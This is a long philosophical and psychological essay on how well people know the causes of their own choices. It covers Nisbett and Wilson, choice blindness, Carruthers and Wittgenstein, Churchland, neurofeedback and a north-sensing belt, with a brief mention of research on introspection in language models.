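In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report a study presented as a consumer survey in shops. They showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no. Position also affected the choices of 378 people who compared four different nightgowns. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the position effect by accident, while trying without success to influence shoppers through the smell of the clothes.

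In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of answers like "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers with remarks like "My mother uses Tide". When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some words, the number of students who reported an influence was more than twice the number who had probably been influenced, so even those who agreed may have been guessing.

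People also credit influences that make no difference. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. They cut a passage about the baby's messy crib from some readers' copies. The cut had no detectable effect on the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased that impact.

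Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by asking what would plausibly cause such responses, rather than by consulting a record of what went on in their minds. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that his worst enemies were not at this one.

The best evidence for this came from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women then rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had never seen the file guessed how such details would affect their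 own judgments.

The readers' reports closely matched the observers' guesses, with correlations between .77 and .99 (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). Both groups were right about intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good grades suggest it. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports had almost no relation to the real effects, with correlations of −.31, .14 and .11, and the observers did about as badly. So the readers seemed to gain no advantage from having made the judgements themselves.

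The observers could match the readers because both groups had similar ideas about what influences people. Someone from a very different culture, like Wittgenstein's traveller in the strange country, might lack those ideas. But people can always draw on their own culture's ideas, so they can usually explain themselves in a way they find easy to understand, even when the explanation is false.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers do about their own sensations, plans and feelings. They denied only that people have direct access to the processes that produce their judgements and choices. They admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports.

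### What the shoppers could have known

In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also objected to the statistics. The job application analysis compared averages across all the readers, so it couldn't show whether the women who said the spilled coffee had put them off were the ones who liked the applicant less. When Smith and Miller reanalysed the data, they found clear evidence that readers did have some access to their own processing.

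The small number of details is another weakness. By the usual formula, a correlation of .14 between five reports and five effects is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.85 to .91.

Smith and Miller also thought the question was unfair. Psychologists measure the effect of the spilled coffee by comparing the judgments of people who read about it with those of people who did not. Each woman saw only one version of the file, so she could only imagine how she would have judged the applicant after reading the other.

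The stocking study has a similar problem. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 shoppers would still have chosen the pair on the right. The result shows that position influenced the group, but not that any particular shopper was wrong about the reason for their choice.

Ben Newell and David Shanks raised another objection in a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences on decisions. They argued that a test of awareness must be reliable, cover information relevant to the decision, come soon after it, and be sensitive enough to detect whatever the person knows. In their view, the interviewers in the stocking experiment asked about the wrong thing. Suppose that shoppers examine the pairs from left to right and settle on the latest one if it seems no worse than the others. They would then usually choose the pair on the right without paying attention to where it was, and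 could truthfully deny that they went by position. Nisbett and Wilson had also suggested that the effect might come from a habit of shopping around before deciding. But the shoppers didn't mention this habit either, so the objection shows that the interviewers asked a poor question, but not that the shoppers knew how they had chosen.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related criticism that psychologists have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might notice herself comparing the pairs and hesitating without knowing what made her choose one. The distinction is fair, but it defends introspection by reducing what it is expected to report. People who wonder why they chose a house or a partner usually want to know more than how they went about deciding.

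Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they attend to it. A girl who multiplies 17 by 6 aloud might say "six sevens are forty-two, carry the four", and saying so changes little about how she does the sum. If someone asks her about it a week later, she may have to reconstruct how she did it. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked about influences that their subjects had never attended to, so the subjects' wrong answers are unsurprising.

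Nisbett and Wilson had partly anticipated this reply. An acquaintance told them he knew just how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They pointed out he still could not say how his uncle's name had come to him. He had reported an intermediate result, and they thought people often mistake such results for the process itself. Their argument is convincing for memory, where a single unreported step makes up nearly all of the process, but less convincing for multiplication, because someone who can report every intermediate result has told us most of what we would want to know about the method.

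### Reasons for choosing the other face

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, found a way to test individuals as well as groups. They showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

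After excluding two people who had seen through badly performed tricks, the researchers found that people noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time to choose between two dissimilar faces, people noticed no more than 27% at once. Including swaps that people identified afterwards, when they sorted through the photographs knowing about the trick, brought the total across all conditions to no more than 26%. When the experimenter described such a trick as a hypothetical experiment, 84% of those who had noticed nothing said they would have noticed it. The researchers call the failure to notice the swaps *choice blindness*.

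People who missed a swap explained their choice fluently. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between the reasons given for real choices and swapped ones. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) also analysed the words people used and found very few differences.

Some of the explanations were certainly confabulations, because they mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others must have been about the original choice, as when someone said "because she smiled" while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Many were too general to classify, because they could have described either face.

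Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of their results, on which people usually invent their reasons, but the similarity between invented and truthful explanations does not establish this. A mistaken witness can sound as confident as an accurate one, but that does not show that most witnesses are mistaken.

The researchers also chose to rely mostly on people to speak up when they noticed a swap, and they admit that asking directly at each trial would probably have revealed more detections. They have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if they had been asked to look for them. They argue that friends who ask about our choices do not normally warn us to look out for tricks. This is a reasonable way to study ordinary conversation, but it measures what people notice when they trust the situation, which may be much less than they could notice.

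People may also have been too polite to contradict an experimenter. They had several chances to mention anything odd in the interviews afterwards, so politeness is less likely to be the whole explanation. In a thesis from Lund University, where choice blindness was discovered, Vogel also reports that the effect can arise without deception.

People missed swaps even when they had looked at the photographs. In an earlier version with men's faces on a computer screen, the researchers tracked the eyes of 18 people, who looked at the pictures both before and after choosing but still missed 63% of the swaps.

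### Describing a choice with help

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people might do better if someone coached them in introspection. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues tested this with the swapped photographs in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013). For some choices, an expert conducted an *elicitation interview*, guiding people back to the moment of choosing and asking what they did and noticed, without asking for explanations. With this help, people detected the swap in 80% of cases, compared with about 20% in the original procedure.

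That is a very large difference, and Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can gain access to the process through specific mental acts. The result doesn't establish that they can gain this access. You can notice a swap by remembering which face you chose, without knowing why you chose it. An interview that made someone dwell on a face might help them recognise it later even if everything they said about their reasons was wrong.

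Wittgenstein distrusted introspection as a way of studying the mind. *Wittgenstein on Introspection and Introspectionism* (Waterfall, 2015) collects his objections from several works. One is that nobody else can check what a person finds by attending to their own experience. Another is that someone thinking about a problem has little attention left for observing the thinking, so they have to rely on memory afterwards.

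He also thought that people easily find what they are looking for. In PI §§169–175 he considers the idea that we can feel letters influencing us as we read. If we compare reading a sentence with making sounds while looking at meaningless squiggles, we notice a difference and interpret it as the presence or absence of an influence. But when we simply read, we notice no such influence. If we are asked afterwards what happened, we may feel that something more than looking and speaking *must* have occurred, although we can't remember anything more.

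The photographs partly answer these objections. The experimenter knows which face the person chose, so others can check whether the interview improved the person's memory of it. They can't check the rest of the report in this way, such as the claim that a feeling of warmth came before the person noticed the earrings. When a patient interviewer asks what happened next, the person may give an answer even if nothing happened. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, suggest that defenders and critics of introspection disagree partly because they expect different kinds of knowledge from it. But the claim that the warmth came first is about the order of events, and it can be false whatever we expect of introspection.

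Another of Wittgenstein's objections does not apply to these experiments. In PI §316 he says that watching ourselves think to learn what "think" means is like studying the last move of a chess game to learn what "checkmate" means. The psychologists already knew what choosing was and wanted to know what had happened in a particular choice, which Wittgenstein's point about meaning does not address.

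### Homes to rent

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people know how much different considerations matter to them. Each participant made 100 choices between two imaginary rental homes, which differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given to each feature. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. If someone regularly gave up a better kitchen for a quieter street, for example, they would estimate a higher weight for traffic than for kitchen quality.

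In two versions of the experiment, the reported and estimated weights correlated at .80 and .86 on average. About half the participants had relied on a single feature, which made the report easy, but the averages were still .75 and .82 without them. The correlation was lower, at .57, in a third version, where people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

Participants were worse at saying how they had turned the weights into a choice, such as by adding up all nine features or by considering only the most important one. Between 35% and 47% identified the method that best fitted their choices, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Earlier research had assumed that everyone adds up all the features, but only 40% of these participants did, so older studies may have marked some accurate reports as errors.

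Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Morris and colleagues applied this standard by showing each participant's choices to an observer and paying the observer for accurate guesses about the weights. The participants did better, although nobody paid them for accuracy. Their average correlation was .80 for homes and .57 for films, compared with about .63 and about .32 for the observers.

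The choosers might have had theories about themselves that observers lacked. A woman who has always hated small rooms could correctly guess that she gave a lot of weight to size, without any insight into the choices she had just made. If this explained the results, we might expect people with more experience of renting homes to give more accurate reports, and observers to do better when they resembled the chooser in age or background. The researchers found neither pattern, but they do not regard the matter as settled, because people can know things about themselves that surveys miss.

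The task probably made self-knowledge easier in some ways. The researchers presented the features in a table and told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing. People viewing a real home don't have its features set out in a table, and a smell in the hallway might influence them without their realising it. But 147 decision scientists who read a description of the task, including the instruction to pay attention, predicted an average correlation of only .44 for the homes. Only three predicted .80, and none predicted higher.

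A student thesis by Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge about food. 471 people made 27 choices between foods that differed in nine features, and then ranked the features by importance. The top-ranked feature matched the one that had most influenced their choices for only 12.9% of people, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. But 27 choices give only three for each feature, so the estimates of what influenced people may be poor. A fairer comparison would use as many trials as the study of homes. People may also know less about their food choices because they make them out of habit.

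Morris and colleagues also found that the accuracy of people's reports varied widely between individuals, from near-perfect to worse than chance. People who described themselves as introspective were no more accurate than others. So there may be no single answer to how much access people have to their choices, even for one kind of choice.

### A reason or a cause

Suppose a shopper points to the stockings on the right and says, "These are sheerer." Nisbett and Wilson would treat this as a theory about what caused the choice, but a follower of Wittgenstein could reply that the shopper was giving a *reason*. As Schroeder explains, Wittgenstein thought that a person's reason for doing something is what they can honestly offer to explain and justify it. The reason need not have crossed their mind beforehand, and it is not an inner event that made them act. On this view, the shopper did not fail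 to observe an inner cause, because they were not trying to observe one.

On this reply, the shopper's first answer still counts as a reason. The interviewer asked which stockings were best and then why, and "These are sheerer" is the right kind of answer, while "They were on the right" would not justify the choice. The stockings were identical, so the reason rests on a false belief, as reasons commonly do. A man who takes an umbrella because he wrongly expects rain still has a reason for taking it.

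The reply does not apply to the shopper's second answer. The interviewer asked whether position had any effect, which is a question about causes, and a confident "no" is a causal claim. In experiments by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, people who overheard someone in distress were each less likely to help when there were more bystanders. According to Nisbett and Wilson, Latané and Darley asked about this in every way they could think of, and people, like the shopper, kept denying the influence.

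However, a reason and a cause can both be genuine. A bystander may honestly say that he stayed where he was because what he heard did not sound serious. But it may have sounded harmless because the other people there were doing nothing. His reason is then true but incomplete, and he is wrong to deny that the others influenced him.

The swapped photographs are more difficult for the Wittgensteinian. The man who says he chose the woman for her dark hair is sincere, and dark hair could be a good reason for preferring her. But the woman he actually chose was blonde, so his word can't make dark hair his reason for choosing her. The defence works better for someone who says "She has a nice face", since that could have been a reason for choosing either woman.

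### Interpreting oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers uses evidence of this kind to support a general theory of self-knowledge, which he calls the *interpretive sensory-access theory*. In the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), he argues that we know our own thoughts in much the same way as we know other people's, by interpreting sensory evidence. We have some extra evidence about our own thoughts because we can hear our inner speech and see our mental images. For example, a woman who hears herself say inwardly "I'd better ring Tom" takes herself to have decided to ring him. She interprets the words so quickly that she does not notice doing it.

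Max inferred his anger from the missed flights. On Carruthers's theory, people who are consciously angry also interpret themselves, but faster and with better evidence. Wittgenstein allowed for something like this in unusual cases, such as when a person who wonders whether he really loves someone calls up memories and imagines possible situations (PI §587). But he thought it usually makes no sense to say that people find out by introspection what they believe.

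A defender of direct self-knowledge might say that any interpreting is subpersonal, so we know our own thoughts as directly as we see a cup. Carruthers answers that this defence does not work for self-knowledge, because the traditional claim is that we know our own thoughts in a very different way from other people's. If the same kind of interpretation lies behind both, that claim is false. This seems a good answer to someone who thinks we detect our own thoughts directly, but it leaves Wittgenstein's account of avowals mostly intact, since "I'm angry" can express the speaker's anger whatever processing lies behind it.

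According to the main rival theory, we detect some of our mental states directly. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed in *Mindreading* (2003) that the mind has a monitoring mechanism for this. When a person believes that the shop is shut, the mechanism can use that belief to produce another, "I believe that the shop is shut", without using any evidence about the person. Nichols and Stich thought we *explain* our mental states with a separate ability, which we also use on other people.

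Nisbett and Wilson's results are compatible with both theories. The shoppers knew which stockings they judged best and were wrong only about why. To support his theory, Carruthers needs cases in which people are wrong about the attitude itself. Peters (2017) describes how Carruthers uses experiments in which posture or nodding affected the attitudes people ascribed to themselves. People who nod may say they agree because they interpret the nod as a sign of agreement. But nodding might instead make them agree a little more, in which case a monitoring mechanism would correctly detect the change.

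According to Peters, Carruthers also points out that people in such experiments do not realise that they are interpreting themselves, so it seems to them that they know their attitudes directly even when they do not. This undermines the argument that self-knowledge must be direct because it feels direct, but it does not show that we always interpret ourselves.

Choice blindness is harder for Nichols and Stich's rival theory to explain. A man chooses a photograph of a blonde woman, is handed the photograph he rejected, and says a few seconds later that he preferred the woman in it. Carruthers can say that the man interpreted the photograph in his hand as evidence of his preference. Nichols and Stich would have expected him to use his monitoring mechanism to report his original preference. They could answer that the preference was weak and had already faded, or that he never consulted the mechanism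 because he had no reason to doubt the photograph. Both answers are plausible for strangers' faces, but they would be much less so if people failed to notice a swap between photographs of their own children.

In the experiment with homes to rent, people knew their weights better than observers who had seen all their choices. This counts against the view that we know ourselves only by watching our own behaviour, but it doesn't necessarily favour direct detection. Carruthers allows that we can also draw on evidence observers lack, such as the words we think to ourselves. A participant who kept thinking "too noisy" could have inferred from those words that traffic mattered to her.

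An accurate report of a thought would clearly separate the theories if the person had no inner speech, image, feeling or behaviour to interpret. Some people report having thoughts without words or pictures, but it's hard to rule out that they quickly interpreted their situation. A woman standing in front of an open fridge, for example, has plenty of evidence that she is wondering what to eat. Researchers would have to know what she was thinking without relying on her report, and know that she couldn't have worked it out from her experience or surroundings.

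### Lack of access or lack of a readable form

Most of the mistakes seem to come from a lack of access. The students who had learned "ocean" and "moon" could understand that these words might lead to "Tide", but they had no record of this happening. Similarly, anyone can understand a habit of choosing the last pair they looked at. If the shoppers did this, they seem to have lacked information about the habit's influence on this choice.

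A shopper who accepts that position affected her choice may still find it strange. She can understand that people tend to choose the pair on the right, and even predict that she will do it again, without being able to see position as something *she* would base a choice on. Her lack of understanding is small, and a little like that of the people who knew when the shop assistant would put a bag over his head.

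The swapped photographs are less clear. Some people who missed a swap mentioned the smile of the woman they had originally chosen, so they still had information about her that they could put into words. Yet they did not notice that it conflicted with the picture in front of them. In these cases, the failure seems to have been in comparing the two.

Johansson and colleagues mention several possible reasons why people miss swaps. People may never have stored the first face properly, the second face may have overwritten it, or they may have stored it in a form that consciousness cannot read. The guided interviews count against this last explanation, at least for most people, because questioning should not help if the memory is unreadable. The interviews may have helped people put the memory into words, which they could then compare with the photograph, but in that case the memory can't have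 been very hard to translate.

The weights people gave to features of a home are a better test of the idea that an unfamiliar form prevents self-knowledge. Most people have probably never experienced the importance of a kitchen as a number, but when the researchers asked them to rate it on a 100-point scale, their answers were often accurate.

Perception and memory are more likely places to find processes without a readable form. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that people who readily explain why they like someone are usually at a loss when asked how they judged a distance or remembered a name. They say something like "It just came to me." But they would say the same whether no information about the process had reached them or it had reached them in a form they couldn't use. To show that the information does reach them, researchers would need some sign of it, such as a vague feeling that people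 could learn to interpret.

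## Can a signal from one's own body or brain become intelligible with practice?

Practice might teach people to use a signal that they cannot use at first. An experienced Morse code operator hears words where a beginner hears only beeps. Paul Churchland argued in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985) that we could learn to read our own brain activity in a similar way. Other researchers have played hidden signals from people's muscles and brains back to them as sounds or pictures, and the results only partly support him.

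### Hearing the notes in a chord

Churchland holds that mental states are brain states. On this view, we already introspect our brains whenever we notice a pain or a sensation of red, but we describe what we notice in everyday words. He thinks people learn most introspective distinctions slowly, picking up the ones others already make. If everyday language contained less wisdom about the mind, we would notice less in ourselves. So we might notice more if we mastered the concepts of a completed neuroscience and practised applying them to ourselves until we no longer had to work anything out. We could then introspect dopamine levels, for example, or how fast the cells in a particular pathway were firing.

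His evidence comes from trained perception. A child hears a symphony as a seamless whole, but the same person may conduct it forty years later and hear a sequence of chords made up of separate notes. Skilled musicians can even imagine from a description a chord they have never heard, and then pick it out when someone plays them three or four chords.

Churchland uses this comparison to answer the philosopher Frank Jackson, who imagined a brilliant neuroscientist called Mary. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, so she apparently does not know what it is like to see red. Churchland replies that she might be able to imagine it. She would already recognise her sensations of black and grey as firing rates in her visual cortex, and could imagine the rate for red as a musician imagines an unfamiliar chord. We could test her by showing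 her something red and asking her to identify the resulting state by introspection alone.

But Mary may only have learned new names for experiences she already has. Churchland more or less grants this when he says that introspecting one's brain states would feel "exactly the same" as introspecting one's mind. His temperature example strengthens the objection. Temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules, so he thinks that anyone who can feel how warm the air is can learn to feel that energy. For a gas, the average is 3kT/2, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 21°C, or 294 kelvins, it is about 6.09 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and at 24°C about 6.15 × 10⁻²¹. Someone who can tell these temperatures apart by feel can also tell the energies apart, but no better than before. The new name connects the feeling to a good deal of physics,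 but it doesn't reveal anything more in the feeling itself.

The musician has gained more than a name, because she can hear that one note in the chord is flat and the child can't. Introspecting brain states could be like this only if our experiences have parts we haven't noticed yet. Churchland thought colour sensations might, based on Edwin Land's theory that the visual system identifies a colour by how well a surface reflects light at three wavelengths. Mandik (2006), in *The Introspectibility of Brain States as Such*, quotes a later paper in which Churchland describes a sensation of pink as a "chord" of 95, 80 and 80 hertz. If he is right, we might learn to pick out the three components of pink. But the brain might use all three to produce the sensation without our being aware of any of them separately, just as we aren't aware of the delay between the ears.

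Some philosophers think introspection could never find such components. When we try to attend to our experience of a blue square, they say, we find only blueness and squareness, which belong to the square and not to the experience. Mandik attributes this to habit. Children learn to call objects blue long before they hear about sensations of blue, if they ever do, so they become used to judging the object. He compares the change Churchland proposes to repainting the scale on a thermometer. We usually use the mercury to read the temperature, but if we marked the tube in millimetres, we could read the height of the mercury instead.

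The comparison makes self-measurement seem possible, but it also shows that we might learn little from it. Learning that the mercury stands at 62 millimetres does not tell a woman whether she has a fever. Similarly, the man who is angry about his brother's wedding would not understand his anger any better if he could recognise it as activity in a particular part of his brain.

In *Churchland on Reduction, Qualia, and Introspection* (1985), the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker accepted that we might learn to report dopamine levels "in a quasi-introspective way", and that this might even help us to understand our emotions, but he questioned whether it would be genuine introspection. Suppose that a doctor feels a pain in her side and immediately thinks "kidney stone". Even if she is right and has made no conscious inference, we would normally say that she knows about the stone, not that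 she feels it. Churchland would disagree because, as Mandik explains, he counts an automatic judgement as perception. On Churchland's account, someone who sees steam rising from a cup and automatically judges the coffee to be hot has seen its heat.

He could also answer that the stone only causes the pain, whereas the brain state *is* the pain. This answer works better for a pattern of firing than for a dopamine level, which may be only one cause of a mood. *Introspecting brain* argues against comparing introspection to perception at all, as a follower of Wittgenstein would.

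Learning to recognise one's own neural firing rates would also be difficult in practice, because the learner would need an instrument to measure them before she could check whether she was right. A music student, by contrast, can check what she hears by playing the notes one at a time.

### Firing a single nerve cell

The physician John Basmajian gave people an instrument of this kind in experiments he reported in 1963 and continued for years. A muscle contracts when nerve cells in the spinal cord fire. Each cell controls its own group of muscle fibres, and together they form a *motor unit*. People who bend a thumb don't know which units are active. Basmajian inserted fine wire electrodes into a muscle and connected them to a loudspeaker and a screen, so people could hear and see their own motor units firing.

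Most people learned to fire a single cell while its neighbours stayed silent. They could also change its firing rate on command, and the more able ones imitated drum beats with it. They needed only a general explanation, some encouragement and enough concentration. Basmajian writes that they easily accepted the sounds and images as a new form of "proprioception", the sense by which we normally know what our limbs are doing. Physiologists still disagree about how freely people can choose which cell fires, because the cells that drive a muscle usually start firing in a fairly fixed order.

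Most of the contractions were so gentle that a person's "only awareness of them is through the apparatus". People who wanted to explain how they fired one cell and not another therefore knew little more than that they had tried something and the loudspeaker had clicked.

Ordinary movement is much the same. People who can wiggle their ears usually cannot explain to others how to do it. Basmajian's subjects understood the clicks because he had told them where the clicks came from, and they learned to produce them at will. But they could tell from a click only that a cell had fired.

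### Making a disc grow

In *decoded neurofeedback*, people learn to control a signal without knowing what it is a signal of. Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues introduced the method in 2011. They trained a computer program to recognise the activity in a person's visual cortex as they looked at stripes with a particular slant. The person then lay in a brain scanner with no stripes in view and tried to make a disc on a screen grow. The disc grew when activity in the visual cortex came closer to the pattern for one slant. The researchers did not tell people this, and people did not know that the disc had anything to do with stripes. They still learned to produce the pattern, and afterwards they were better at seeing stripes with that slant.

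*Self-regulation strategy, feedback timing and hemodynamic properties modulate learning* simulates this kind of training with a model visual cortex of 1,000 small regions. Of these, 80% do not respond to slant, and the rest divide equally among eight slants. A program converts the whole noisy pattern into one number, the likelihood that it matches the pattern for the target slant. In a real experiment, the person sees only that number, as the size of the disc. Nobody could work out from the disc alone what the program was measuring. People can still learn by trial and error, because they can repeat whatever they were doing when the disc grew, even if they can't say what it was.

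*Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* describes a later experiment with patterns of brain activity that go with high or low confidence in one's own judgements. Ten people trained for two days on each pattern, making about 160 attempts a day. The training changed how confident they were but not how well they did. After each session, the researchers asked participants how they had made the disc bigger. One had been counting, another had focused on the disc and another had thought about food. Participants also guessed whether they had trained on high or low confidence first, and did no better than chance.

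The question about groups is a weak test of whether participants knew. Only nine people answered it, so at least eight would have had to guess correctly to do significantly better than chance. They also answered two or five months after the training. Newell and Shanks require a test of awareness to come soon after the event, which seems reasonable here because people could easily have had an inkling and forgotten it. The remarks about counting and food are better evidence because the researchers collected them straight away, though people may have tried several things and mentioned only one.

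The review *Neurofeedback* describes an experiment in which people received rewards for producing certain patterns of brain activity but did not know they were getting feedback. They thought the researchers were studying how the brain processes rewards. Some of them produced more of the rewarded patterns as a result. Others did not, so the method is far from reliable, but the successes make it less likely that such learning always depends on guessing what the experimenter wants.

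People can more easily say how they control a signal if it goes with something they can think about. *Selective visual attention to drive cognitive brain–machine interfaces* describes twelve patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a brain region involved in memory. They saw two overlaid pictures, each half visible, and tried to make one clear and the other vanish. How visible each picture was depended on the firing of four nerve cells. The patients succeeded by concentrating on what the target picture showed. They could have explained how they did it, but their explanation would have been about the picture, not their nerve cells.

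People can also detect a state without identifying it, as the woman on the doorstep did when she felt uneasy before remembering the stove. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report a similar result in two large language models. They added a pattern associated with a concept to a model's internal activity and asked whether it detected an implanted thought. The models often answered yes but named the wrong concept. In one model, 75% of the wrong answers were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people invent explanations of their own responses.

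Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that language models monitor their own states. Four models often reported an implanted thought when only the prompt's wording had pushed them towards a concept. They may therefore have detected only that something was unusual.

### The belt that points north

A direction-sensing belt provides information about the world, not the wearer's brain, but it is a good test of whether practice can change what a meaningless sensation is like. Saskia Nagel and colleagues introduced the first version in *Beyond sensory substitution* (2005). The belt contains a compass and vibrates on whichever side of the waist faces north. If the wearer turns left, the buzz moves round to the right.

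In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2016), König, Schumann and colleagues wanted to test a theory of perception from Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, who hold that perceiving consists in mastering how sensations change as we move. If so, someone who had mastered the belt should perceive something new. Nine people wore it during all their waking hours for seven weeks. They spent about an hour and a half a day moving around outdoors and paying attention to how they perceived space. Five others did the same without a belt.

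*The experience of new sensorimotor contingencies by sensory augmentation* (Kaspar, König and colleagues, 2014) reports substantial changes in what the wearers experienced. Eight of the nine reported a new sense of space, and nobody in the other group did. In the first week, one wearer said that places now had additional information "which I can't yet connect globally", and another felt the signal as a pointer towards the university or the desk at home. By the sixth week, one said that space was "getting wider and deeper" and extended beyond what was in sight. Another noticed that they had been using the signal without being aware of it. The wearers came to feel where things were, but none came to feel the earth's magnetic field itself.

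The weekly ratings are less dramatic. On a five-point scale, the wearers' ratings of their perception of space rose by 0.11 points a week, or about two-thirds of a point between the first week and the seventh. Ratings from people without belts hardly changed. The wearers also rated how much they perceived the signal as vibration and how much as "something different". Both answers count positively towards a single score, which rose by 0.24 points a week. Unless the researchers reversed one of the answers, we can't tell from that rise whether the wearers were starting to perceive a direction instead of a buzz.

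Expectation may explain some of this. König and colleagues chose motivated people who were good at describing their experiences, and the comparison group did not wear a dummy belt that buzzed at random. The wearers knew their device was unusual and that the researchers were interested in how it changed their perception. A large improvement in navigation would support their reports, but there is little evidence of one. In one test, they walked eight winding routes while remembering numbers and then tried to return to the start. The belt made no significant difference. A summary from the DFG, the German research funder, mentions small to moderate reductions in error.

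Other experiments depend less on what people say about their experience. Schumann and O'Regan (2017), in *Sensory augmentation*, turned the compass signal into a sound that seemed to come from a fixed direction. People sat in the dark on a rotating chair while the sound exaggerated or understated how far they had turned. Afterwards, they felt turns as longer or shorter than before, even with the sound off, which is hard to explain as deliberate interpretation of the sound. *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* reports that people who had trained with the belt for six weeks, and who wore it while exploring a virtual environment, learned the layout better than people without a belt. The comparison does not separate the effect of the training from that of wearing the belt.

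*Can perception be extended to a “feel of north”?* (Witzel, Lübbert and colleagues, 2022) reports less success with a device that indicates north by a sound like wind in the ears. Witzel and colleagues argue that a real feeling of north would have to be automatic, like hearing where a voice comes from, and five days of training did not make people's responses automatic enough. Five days is much less than seven weeks, so this does not refute the belt wearers' reports, but Witzel and colleagues also describe the earlier belt results as mixed.

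Their test is about whether people *feel* north, not whether they understand the signal. A hiker who uses a compass to slowly work out which way to go understands the compass. The belt wearers could understand the buzz in this sense from the start, because they knew that it pointed north. With practice, most of them seem to have stopped working out where things were and begun to feel it. This change is a little like the difference between Max concluding that he must be angry with his mother and simply saying that he is.

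### Signals and their uses

The wearers could act on the signal all day. They could turn round and feel the buzz move, or follow it down a street and check whether they ended up where they expected. The people who made the disc grow could only watch it get bigger. They could not compare it with anything else, so they had no way to discover that it was related to slanted stripes or confidence.

This suggests that a signal becomes meaningful when people can act on it and see what happens. But the wearers also knew what the signal was about, while the neurofeedback researchers deliberately kept this from their participants. The wearers had seven weeks of practice, too, compared with four days in the experiment on confidence. A fairer comparison would give people a belt without telling them what it does. They might well find out, because the buzz would come from the same side whenever they walked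 a familiar street in the same direction, whereas someone watching the disc could go on for years without learning what it meant.

Wittgenstein wrote in PI §43 that in a large class of cases "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". He was writing about words, and the researchers who developed the belt relied on O'Regan and Noë instead, but the disc fits his view quite well. Although its size depended on a pattern of brain activity, the people watching it used it as a score, so to them it meant how well they were doing.

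A supporter of Churchland can explain this too. Mandik reports that Churchland distinguished what a sensation reliably indicates from what a person automatically judges when they have it. The sight of a large disc indicated a certain pattern in the visual cortex, but people judged only that they were succeeding. If they had known what the disc measured and practised long enough, they might have automatically judged that the pattern was there. Neither the disc nor the belt lets us choose between these explanations.

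O'Regan and Noë's theory also differs from Wittgenstein's view. Someone alone on an island could learn how the buzz changes as she turns, and O'Regan and Noë would expect her to perceive something new. Wittgenstein thought that using a word depends on customs and on the possibility of correction. The islander could make mistakes, such as following the buzz and missing the beach. Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of such mistakes is enough for a standard of correctness in Wittgenstein's sense, or whether she would need other people.

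Wittgenstein's diarist is a closer parallel for signals from one's own body. His "S" gains a use once it goes with a rise in his blood pressure. Similarly, one of Basmajian's subjects might learn to say "That one fired" with the loudspeaker off and the screen turned away. Anyone who could see the screen could check whether she was right, so her words would have a use even if she could say nothing more about what she had noticed.

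People may sometimes learn to read their own feelings like this without any equipment. Suppose the woman who feels uneasy on her doorstep always goes back to check. After a few years, she learns that this unease, which she couldn't interpret before, nearly always means she has left something on in the kitchen, while a slightly different kind means she has forgotten an appointment. Max would find it harder to learn what his feelings mean. He might decide that a tight jaw means he is angry with his mother, but he can't check this the way the woman can check her stove.
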